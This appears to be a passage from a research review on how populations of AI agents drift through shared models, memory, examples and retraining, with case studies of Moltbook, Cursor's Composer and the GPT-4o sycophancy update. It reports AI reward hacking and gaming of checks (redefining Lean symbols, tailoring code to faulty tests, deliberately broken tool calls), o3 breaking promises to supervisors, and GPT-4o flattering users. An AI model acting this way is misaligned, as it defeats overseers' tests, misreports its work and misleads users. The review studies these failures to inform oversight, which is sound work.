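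Sharing a model therefore made the outcomes somewhat more alike, but they still differed considerably. The effect varied, with an overlap of 0.77 between runs of GPT-5.1 but only 0.28 for one group of runs on a Claude Sonnet model. Similar final prompts do not prove that the runs moved in the same direction, because the prompts may have been just as similar at the start.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes five chains of language models, each with its own random seed, in which every model learned from text written by its predecessor. Over ten generations, the statistical difference between the chains' language fell from 0.042 to 0.019. All five approached the same style, with regular grammar and fewer kinds of sentence. In the drift model's terms, a restoring force pulled the chains towards a resting level different from their starting point, so the mean moved while the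 spread shrank. The measurements concern grammar and vocabulary, and it is unclear whether values would behave the same way.

#### Shared directions in misaligned models

Research on emergent misalignment has measured how much separately trained models have in common. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 result by Soligo and colleagues, who trained models on different bad datasets and calculated a "misalignment direction" for each model from its internal activity. The directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. If a fleet's agents had drifted in these directions, a cosine of 0.8 would mean that the common part of their movement was twice as large as the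 part private to each agent.

To find the source of this similarity, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model in its misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads cut the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Restoring the outputs of randomly chosen heads had much less effect. The final test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from one small model.

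*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the shared structure to the original model, arguing that harmful training uses internal directions that were already present and relate to the characters the model can play. Removing these directions from the model's activity eliminated the misaligned behaviour. But freezing the weights along them during training did not stop the misalignment from developing, so an operator could not rule out this kind of drift with that protection alone.

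Li and colleagues found that models trained from the same base model developed similar directions only when their training examples also had a similar format. In one model, the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure computer code had a cosine of −0.04, so they were unrelated. In another model, rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the cosine with the original direction to 0.46. In one test, removing the direction associated with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

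If the same holds for gradual learning, a thousand customer-service assistants would be more likely to drift in the same direction than a mix of customer-service and programming assistants. Nobody has tested this, and the models in these experiments learned from deliberately harmful examples, which most deployed agents would rarely encounter.

#### Similar rewards

Rewards can make agents change in similar ways even when their tasks differ. In SEABENCH, agents received feedback on whether they had completed a job but never on whether they had done it safely. Every agent therefore had a reason to become more thorough and decisive but received no signal to become more careful.

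Shao and colleagues let a program redesign a coding agent's workflow and rewarded it only for the agent's score on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best design made three attempts at each problem and chose among them. The agent's refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the design looked harmless. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tended to be the most dangerous. Other operators who optimise for the same score might well arrive at similar designs without exchanging information.

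### Why a single run is not enough

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had private memories and could talk, trade, vote, steal and set fire to buildings. All five towns had the same rules and starting conditions, but the agents ran on different models. In the town where all ten ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, everyone survived and nobody committed a crime. All ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents died within four days. All the Gemini 3 Flash agents survived despite constant violence and arson, and all the GPT-5-mini agents died after failing to organise themselves. In the fifth town, which mixed the four models, three agents survived.

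The published figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues repeated each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied, but readers can't judge how much without the other runs. One collapse in one run is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of collapse as low as 5%. Ten collapses in ten runs would raise that lower bound to 74%.

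The finer comparisons between towns need replication most. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, and the paper interprets the difference as restraint learned from better-behaved neighbours. But the first rate comes from a town that its agents destroyed within four days, and one run of each town isn't enough to separate the influence of neighbours from the effect of a bad start. The paper also suggests that the mixed town slightly corrupted the Claude agents, whose rate rose from zero to 0.04%, but that rise consists of three acts by one agent.

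Agents running on the same model also differed within the mixed town. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 offences, while the third committed three. Their assigned roles may explain some of this gap, and chance events early in the run may explain the rest. Running the town again with the same roles could show whether the same two agents again commit so many offences.

Adding agents to each town would not solve the problem. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) compares copies of one model that could interact with each other to matched copies that could not, and recommends counting each interacting population as a single observation, however many agents it contains. Copies that only wrote text by themselves also drifted in their answers to unrelated personality questions, though less than those that interacted. Imitation between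 agents is therefore not the only source of change, so measuring its effect requires a control group of isolated learners.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports ten runs of a society of fifty agents. In every run, agents that had begun by mixing widely settled into a small number of lasting pairs. This pairing is a reliable result for that system, but it concerns who talks to whom, and the same design has not yet shown whether a fleet's values would move in the same direction each time. The researchers also exchanged memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and agents without one, and found that accumulated experience alone could change an agent's measured behaviour.

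## Experiments on agents that share feedback, memory or examples

Agents that learn privately can drift in the same direction, but each changes only through its own learning. When agents share a training signal, a memory store or one another's finished work, a change in one place can spread to all of them. The right response depends on the kind of change. Resetting the agents only delays a persistent trend, but if one agent's deviation is spreading, the operator may still be able to stop it before the others copy it.

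### Shared feedback

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its users and developers want, or whatever its grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

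To tell the two apart, they changed what the model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

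R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

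The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. An early version broke its promise in 40% of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and in 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. If both versions had been tested only when they believed that the grader rewarded honesty, training would have seemed to make the model more honest.

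This looks like a trend, but a single run can't rule out a series of common shocks. The researchers estimate a probability of almost 1 that the average gap increased, but that applies to these particular versions, not to what another run would produce. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, and results on the others were mixed. Two other models give some support for a trend. Redwood Research had trained them on programming tasks, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. After that training, the gap in the grader's favour on one choice of style had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

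A provider that retrains a released model on user feedback applies the same kind of pressure, and the retraining changes every agent running on that model. But the feedback comes partly from users' reactions instead of automatic tests, and a released model has usually had the safety training that the o3 run left out. The o3 results are therefore better evidence of the direction in which shared feedback can push agents than of how fast they would change.

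They also suggest how a trend could later produce common shocks. Suppose retraining teaches a fleet of refund assistants to pursue good ratings as an end in itself. Nobody notices as long as fair decisions earn good ratings. If the company then changes its survey to cover only speed, and the assistants learn of this, they may all become hasty at once.

### Shared memory

In an experiment by Dabas and colleagues, each agent read memories of one user's preferences. Depending on the model, these memories raised the rate of degraded tool settings by 0.33 to 0.78 compared with neutral memories. If a thousand agents running the same model read the same entries, they would all tend to shift in the same direction, and averaging across the agents would not cancel the shift.

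Sharing a store could also make the shift larger. In another test, Dabas and colleagues kept the number of memories fixed and varied the share that expressed impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded settings at a rate of 0.07 when no memories were impatient, 0.88 when a quarter were, and 0.89 when all were. GPT-5.4's rate also started at 0.07 but rose gradually to 0.31.

Suppose a quarter of a fleet's users are impatient and all its agents run on Gemini. With private memories, a quarter of the agents have a rate of 0.89 and the rest 0.07, so the fleet averages about 0.28. If the agents instead share one memory store and each reads a representative sample, a quarter of what each agent reads comes from impatient users, and the average is 0.88. A GPT-5.4 fleet would average 0.13 with private memories, and about the same with a shared store if its rate is roughly proportional to the share of memories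 from impatient users. Sharing removes the differences between agents in both fleets, but it roughly triples the Gemini fleet's average.

One batch of such notes would act as a common shock, since the next batch might come from unusually cautious users. If most contributors leaned the same way, the notes would produce a trend instead. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because a language model generated the memories and no agents contributed to a common store. A store written by a fleet would hold entries about many people, some entries would contradict each other, and agents might give less weight to a stranger's preferences.

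Two of the findings suggest that agents would not do this reliably. The memory systems that Dabas and colleagues tested often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so a remark about eating quickly could be retrieved as a general instruction to be quick. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories only reduced its rate of degraded settings from 0.50 to 0.33.

#### Private and shared memory compared

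Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, directly compared agents that had only lessons from their own user's history with agents that could also read a pool of lessons from all users. They measured task success, not values. Sharing raised success on steps of web-browsing tasks by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. The benefit disappeared when an agent's own history already covered almost all the websites it had to use.

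The pool also passed on faults. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, success fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 points with private memory. They caution that this does not prove that private memory is more robust. The private lessons in this test came only from other websites, so their quality already mattered less.

In another version, agents could also see other users' preferences. Some agents applied another user's preference to their own user, even though the entries were labeled and the instructions forbade it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination.

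The best method of maintaining the pool was to have a language model merge similar lessons within each user's history and then across users. In one of three sets of coding tasks, this left a single entry in the pool, compared with 493 when the system only added entries, and the agents scored higher. This method would also spread a mistake most widely, since any distortion in that one entry could affect every agent that used it.

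No published experiment appears to have made the same comparison for values or measured whether a shared store reduces the spread between agents. Such an experiment would need several fleets of each kind.

#### A store written by its readers

In the Google DeepMind trial, a cheat spread among 100 agents through a shared library of their own proofs. The agents were proving mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent discovered it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before this, and the exploit then helped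 them "solve" the remaining 34.

Here one agent's deviation became common, but not universal. About 24% of the agents resisted by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, although they had no means of stopping the exploit. The library therefore shifted the population's average behavior and also divided the agents. The agent that found the trick had also saved it in its own memory for future runs, so emptying the library would have left a copy there. The trial had no comparison group with private memories, so it can't show how many agents would have found the trick by themselves.

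Cleaning such a store is harder if nobody knows who wrote each entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the loss of this information as one of four ways a fleet's memory can fail. In the system tested, other agents could see a new entry in about the time one search takes, which leaves little time to catch a bad entry before another agent reads it.

### Shared examples

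Agents can also learn from one another's behaviour without anyone writing down a lesson. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned from their own rewards and agents that also saw what others did. In both cases the model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents changed only because their prompts included a record of past choices and rewards.

For each mathematics problem, the agents that learned alone could either write code and lose 0.7 points or reason without it and lose 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, for a net gain of 1.0 without code or 0.5 with it. After up to five easy problems, each agent attempted a hard one. The researchers had trained two versions of the Qwen model to use code, one on pairs of better and worse responses and the other by reinforcement learning.

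| Model | Used code on hard problems: no easy problems first → five (%) | Hard problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on response pairs | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 → 47.1 | 32.5 → 25.5 |

Code use fell in all four models, so agents in a fleet given mostly easy work could all drift the same way without communicating. The final accuracy differences between the three Qwen versions are too small to establish Han and colleagues' conclusion that the trained versions eventually performed worse than the original. Accuracy was measured on only 157 hard problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

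Whether the agents became misaligned is also debatable. The paper gives the reward for a hard problem as 5.0 points, which makes using code worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the sample prompt, which contains a hard problem, lists a reward of only 1.2 points. With that reward, code would have to raise the chance of success by 42 percentage points, so avoiding it could often be sensible.

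#### Groups that tip

In the group experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude, the paper's term for paying into a common pool. If enough of them paid, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, those who had paid lost 20% and the others lost nothing. The agents played three rounds, and after each one they saw everyone's choices and the outcome.

When success required four contributors, 76.8% of the untrained agents contributed at first. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with response pairs and 35.7% with reinforcement learning. When success required two or four contributors, early successes led more agents to contribute. In one group trained by reinforcement learning that needed four contributors, the number rose from five to seven to eight. When success required six or eight, early failures lowered the contribution rate, often almost to zero.

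Chance affects the first round, and the agents' reactions to that round then push the group towards one of two extremes. This differs from both a steady trend and a common shock that later shocks may reverse. If eight agents each have a 35.7% chance of paying in, at least four will do so about 31% of the time. Two groups of identical agents could therefore end up behaving in opposite ways. Returning a group to its starting state would clear its history, but in the next first round there would again be about a 31% chance that at least four agents pay in.

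The percentages are rough because they correspond to 43, 32 and 20 of only 56 decisions, or seven groups of eight. The choice was also a weak test of values, so the experiment is better evidence of how a choice spreads than of how a moral constraint erodes. In the published prompt, the agents' goal is to maximise their capital, their options are to invest or keep the money, and a successful investment benefits everyone.

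In a second group experiment, agents negotiated over a number, such as a city's limit on night-time noise. Some were assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Agents failed to follow their roles more often in lopsided groups, where those in the minority were more susceptible to the majority's influence. Failures increased over six rounds for the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed rare for a version of Qwen trained to keep to its role. Training can therefore help agents resist social pressure in some settings, although it only delayed the spread of collusion in others.

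#### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a clearer violation in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to tailor code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

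When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so problems that made cheating especially tempting may explain some of the gap. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated when the record contained no cheat and 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. The figures were 9% and 86% for GPT-4.1, and 17% and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. This is stronger evidence that the example itself caused agents to cheat, although the effect on Luna is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

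Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. A fleet's susceptibility therefore depends heavily on its model, and agents that share a susceptible model can fail together.

Honest examples did not spread as easily as cheats. Even when the record included an honest agent's note about stopping beside its code, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Because agents favoured the cheat, copying moved the fleet's average in one direction, as the Price equation predicts for biased copying. If good and bad examples had been equally influential, sharing them could have moved the average either way.

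Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. By design, one agent in each network always cheated and 64 were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one cheated 2% of the time. Vaid did not randomly assign which of the remaining agents had cheating neighbours, so conditions that neighbours shared, such as whether honest agents posted warnings, could explain part of this gap.

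On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in any of 3,055 submissions, so a persistent cheater isn't always enough to make cheating spread. The result doesn't show that agents who had cheated on the first problem later stopped, because the number of submissions matches four separate networks over four rounds.

### Removing the first offender

Vaid's experiments give several reasons why removing the first agent that cheats may not be enough. One is that agents that have already seen the cheat can carry the habit into new work. In one test, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record and with neither the offender nor its code still in view. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. An operator would therefore have to restart the exposed agents as well.

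Restarting the agents removed most of the effect. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39% cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The restart therefore reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 7. This suggests that the habit depended mostly on the conversation history, but the notes in this experiment covered just one problem. Vaid points out that nobody knows whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment if it entered a shared memory or a set of training data.

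Rejecting a bad example is also less effective than keeping agents from seeing it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A warning in the team chat worked much better if the record had not already labelled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

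Other agents may also start cheating independently. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 agents per network (11%) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them must have had another reason. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one such reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record.

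Even at the 7% rate for agents working alone, a team of 16 would have a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats if the agents acted independently. The rules can make cheating more likely. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do so. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would prevent such cheating from entering the record as a success.

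## What deployed systems show

Deployed agents face real users for months at a time, and some populations of agents have more in common than others. On Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, thousands of people set up and run their own agents. In the best-known study of Moltbook, agents changed in unrelated directions. Cursor and OpenAI, by contrast, each serve one model to a product's users, so an update changes every copy at once. Both companies have described user feedback pushing an entire product in one direction.

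### Measuring drift on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed about 290,000 posts from Moltbook's launch in late January 2026 to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts about similar subjects close together. For each agent with at least ten posts, let A be the average embedding of the first half of its posts and B the average of the second half. Let M be the average of B − A over all agents, and G the average of all posts on the platform. The study calculates three quantities for each agent:

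- drift size, 1 − cos(A, B), which is zero if the average subject of the agent's posts stayed the same;
- direction consistency, cos(B − A, M), which is 1 if the agent moved in the same direction as the group's mean and zero if the two directions are unrelated;
- movement towards the centre, cos(B, G) − cos(A, G), which is positive if the agent's later posts were closer to the platform's average.

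Drift was generally modest, and smaller among agents that posted more. Direction consistency clustered near zero, and agents were as likely to move away from the centre as towards it. The daily average of all posts settled within days, although individual posts still differed widely. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that each agent's drift is idiosyncratic and that the agents do not drift in a common direction.

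The researchers also looked for social causes by checking whether agents moved towards their own best-rated recent posts, and whether an agent that commented on a post then wrote more like it. The results looked much the same when they shuffled the ratings or substituted a random post from the same day. But a random post from the same day also reflects the topics that were popular across the platform that day, so this comparison cancels out common movement and can't be used to detect it.

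### What a cosine near zero leaves open

A common movement can be barely noticeable in individual agents and still dominate the average. Suppose each agent's squared movement is 1, of which 0.01 is common to all agents and 0.99 is private. The common part has a length of √0.01, or 0.1. In a large population, the mean movement M points almost exactly along the common part, so the cosine between an agent's movement and M is only about 0.1. But averaging over 10,000 agents leaves the common part of M's squared length at 0.01 and shrinks the private part to 0.99/10,000, or about 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of the common part.

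If all the movement were private, the cosine would still average about 0.01, because each agent contributes a little to M. It matters whether the cosines average 0.01 or 0.1, but "near zero" could describe either. The length of M would help distinguish the two cases, since common movement would make M about ten times as long in this example.

Sampling noise makes a common direction harder to see. An agent that never changes but writes about varied subjects will have different values of A and B by chance. With ten posts, A and B are averages of only five posts each, and the squared gap between them will be about ten times as large as with 100 posts. Noise alone could therefore make active agents look more stable, and Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that small samples may affect the less active ones. If 90% of the measured squared movement were noise, a common part that made up 1% of the measured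 movement would be 10% of the real movement.

The embeddings also track topics, which are a poor guide to values. An agent may write about cooking one week and cryptocurrency the next without any change in what it is willing to do. And thousands of agents could become more willing to reveal their owners' passwords while still writing about the same subjects. To detect that change, researchers would have to give the agents the same requests repeatedly and record what they did.

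The platform's average did not stay stable for long either. On 9 February, the day after the study's data end, automated messages for trading a Moltbook token made up 96% of all posts (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *MoltNet*). This suddenly changed the topic of the average post, but it is not evidence that any agent's values had changed.

Agents can also share a tendency to drift without drifting in the same direction. If a poet and an accountant both stray from their assigned characters, they may move in opposite directions, and their movements will cancel in M. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts and comments with the agents' self-descriptions. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days. This suggests a common loss of fidelity that direction consistency could miss. But the descriptions were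 a poor guide to behaviour from the start, since the median similarity was 0.491 even when posts and comments were paired with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts were less similar to their descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. They interpret this as drift caused by social rewards. But the upvotes need not be the cause. Similarity was already falling over time, so posts after almost any date would tend to be less similar than those before it.

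### Longer records of the same platform

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) sampled up to 750 recent posts roughly every six hours during April and May. Among posts of similar age, the average embeddings of neighbouring samples had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Most of this similarity came from a direction that posts shared throughout the period. After Kopteva subtracted the two-month average, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.36 and 0.39. A cosine similarity close to 1 between two days' averages is therefore weak evidence that the population has not changed.

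Kopteva concludes that the population's centre moves between observations, but sampling noise could account for much of the measured movement. The average similarity between two posts in a sample was about 0.11 in April. At that similarity, the averages of two independent samples of 750 posts would typically be 0.049 apart (√(2 × 0.89/750)) even if the population had not changed. The measured distance between neighbouring samples averaged 0.057, which leaves real movement of perhaps 0.03 (√(0.057² − 0.049²)).

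Some of the movement seems real, because samples taken close together in time were more alike than samples taken far apart. Most of the extra similarity disappeared within hours, a smaller part lasted three or four days, and almost none remained after a week. This looks more like fading common shocks than a trend. For example, agents may all discuss a news story for a day and then move on. Kopteva treats shared outside events as the main alternative to the idea that older posts on the platform influence newer ones.

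The longer record also shows that a trend over a few months may not last. The average similarity between posts fell from 0.111 in April to 0.101 in May and 0.095 in June, then rose to 0.117 in July and 0.123 in early August. A study that ended in June could have reported that the agents were steadily becoming more diverse.

### Changes in who takes part

A forum's average can move even if none of its agents change. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 days of data from 42 of Moltbook's topical forums. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight, while the platform as a whole became more diverse. To test whether platform-wide changes, such as updates to the underlying language models, were responsible, the researchers subtracted each week's overall average. Similarity still rose in 32 of the 42 forums.

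Yet agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those in the forum they joined, with a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen forum. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average stayed longer (3.7 weeks versus 3.4) and posted more often (8.1 times a week versus 6.8). This is an example of the selection term of the Price equation in a real population. Resetting the long-standing agents would not reverse the change, because they are not producing it.

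The evidence for selection by writing style is weaker than the evidence that individual agents did not converge. A first post in a cybersecurity forum is usually about cybersecurity, so it will resemble other posts there. Li, Han and colleagues found that agents' profile descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity, but a profile is a poor measure of a post's topic.

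### Who controls the agents, and whether they learn

Moltbook's agents are less independent than their number suggests. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. If an owner's 88 agents share a template, one edit to it can change them all, and an observer who knew only the agents' names would count 88 separate changes.

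People also prompt individual agents to post. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests human involvement. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li interprets as a sign of human influence. Only 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, the range expected of agents running on their own.

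A 44-hour shutdown provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after it. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown could have distorted the measure. An agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.4, so the classification is reliable only if it excludes that gap.

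It is also unclear how many of the agents can learn. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, whereas Li, Han and colleagues say that the agents do not appear to have long-term memories of their own experience. If most agents retain nothing between sessions, their stability is weak evidence about agents that retain what they learn. An observer who sees only the posts could also mistake an owner's edits to an agent for learning.

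### Retraining one model on users' reactions

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from use, and a new version can reach users every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards and penalties. In comparisons between versions, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Their March 2026 account also describes two faults that the training produced.

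One involved tool calls, the structured requests a coding agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so a broken call avoided the penalty that a failed attempt at a hard task could receive. Suppose success scores 1 point and failure −1. An attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the zero for a broken call. Composer began to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, attempting the task has a higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of success.

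The other fault was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalise asking too many. According to Jackson and colleagues, the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor detected the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

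Both faults are examples of a trend, because the same incentive was present in every training cycle and every user received the resulting weights. Restoring an older version would have removed the habit only briefly, because training on the old reward would have produced it again and there were as many as 33 new versions in a week. Cursor removed the cause by changing the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in simulated tests, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that annoy people, as a broken tool call probably would, but less so for faults that improve the metrics an operator watches. For example, if a model attempts only safe edits, users may keep a larger share of its edits even though it is doing less of the work.

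Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version could then drift in response to its own users, so Cursor would have to track how much the versions differ from each other as well as how they change on average.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Users may even reward a fault such as sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

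OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

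A small change in the balance between signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than an honest one, while user ratings score it 2 points higher. If ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. At a weight of 0.3, training discourages flattery slightly, and at 0.4 it encourages it. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

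The update passed its checks before release because none of them measured sycophancy specifically. Offline tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also compared the update with the existing model in a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the update. But the comparison relied on ratings, stated preferences and usage, which a flattering model could improve.

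The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block future releases, even when user tests look good.

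By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

#### What the rollback could cure

The rollback fully reset the weights. Because all the copies shared them, OpenAI could undo the update for everyone without examining individual agents. The rollback also undid any improvements from the update.

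Rolling back GPT-4o could not correct faults that the previous version already had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, and described the restored version only as more balanced. OpenAI planned further changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Restoring the earlier weights also did not change what the company rewarded. Training the next update with the same mixture of signals might well have produced the same behaviour. OpenAI therefore said it would emphasise long-term satisfaction more when using feedback and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

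The rollback may also have left some effects in users' stored memories. OpenAI reported that these memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A memory saved during a flattering conversation could remain after the model was rolled back, and OpenAI's accounts of the incident do not mention removing any. The rollback also came too late for people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

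One update is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o was trending towards sycophancy or had undergone a single common shock. The feedback signal is a reason to expect repeated pressure in the same direction, but OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could observe a series of similar ones.

### What is missing without a comparison group

Observing a change in a deployed population isn't enough to tell whether learning caused it. Outside events, edits by owners, a provider's new model or the arrival of different users could each produce the same change. The most useful comparison, as in SEABENCH, would be with copies that run in the same place over the same period but cannot learn.

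Human forums are a poor substitute for forums of AI agents. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang et al., 2026) measured how much words changed in use from one week to the next. The average change was 0.226 on Moltbook, an agent forum, and 0.120 on Reddit. The size of a word's change one week had an average correlation with its size the next week of 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 on Moltbook, but the Moltbook correlation was no higher than that obtained by shuffling the weeks.

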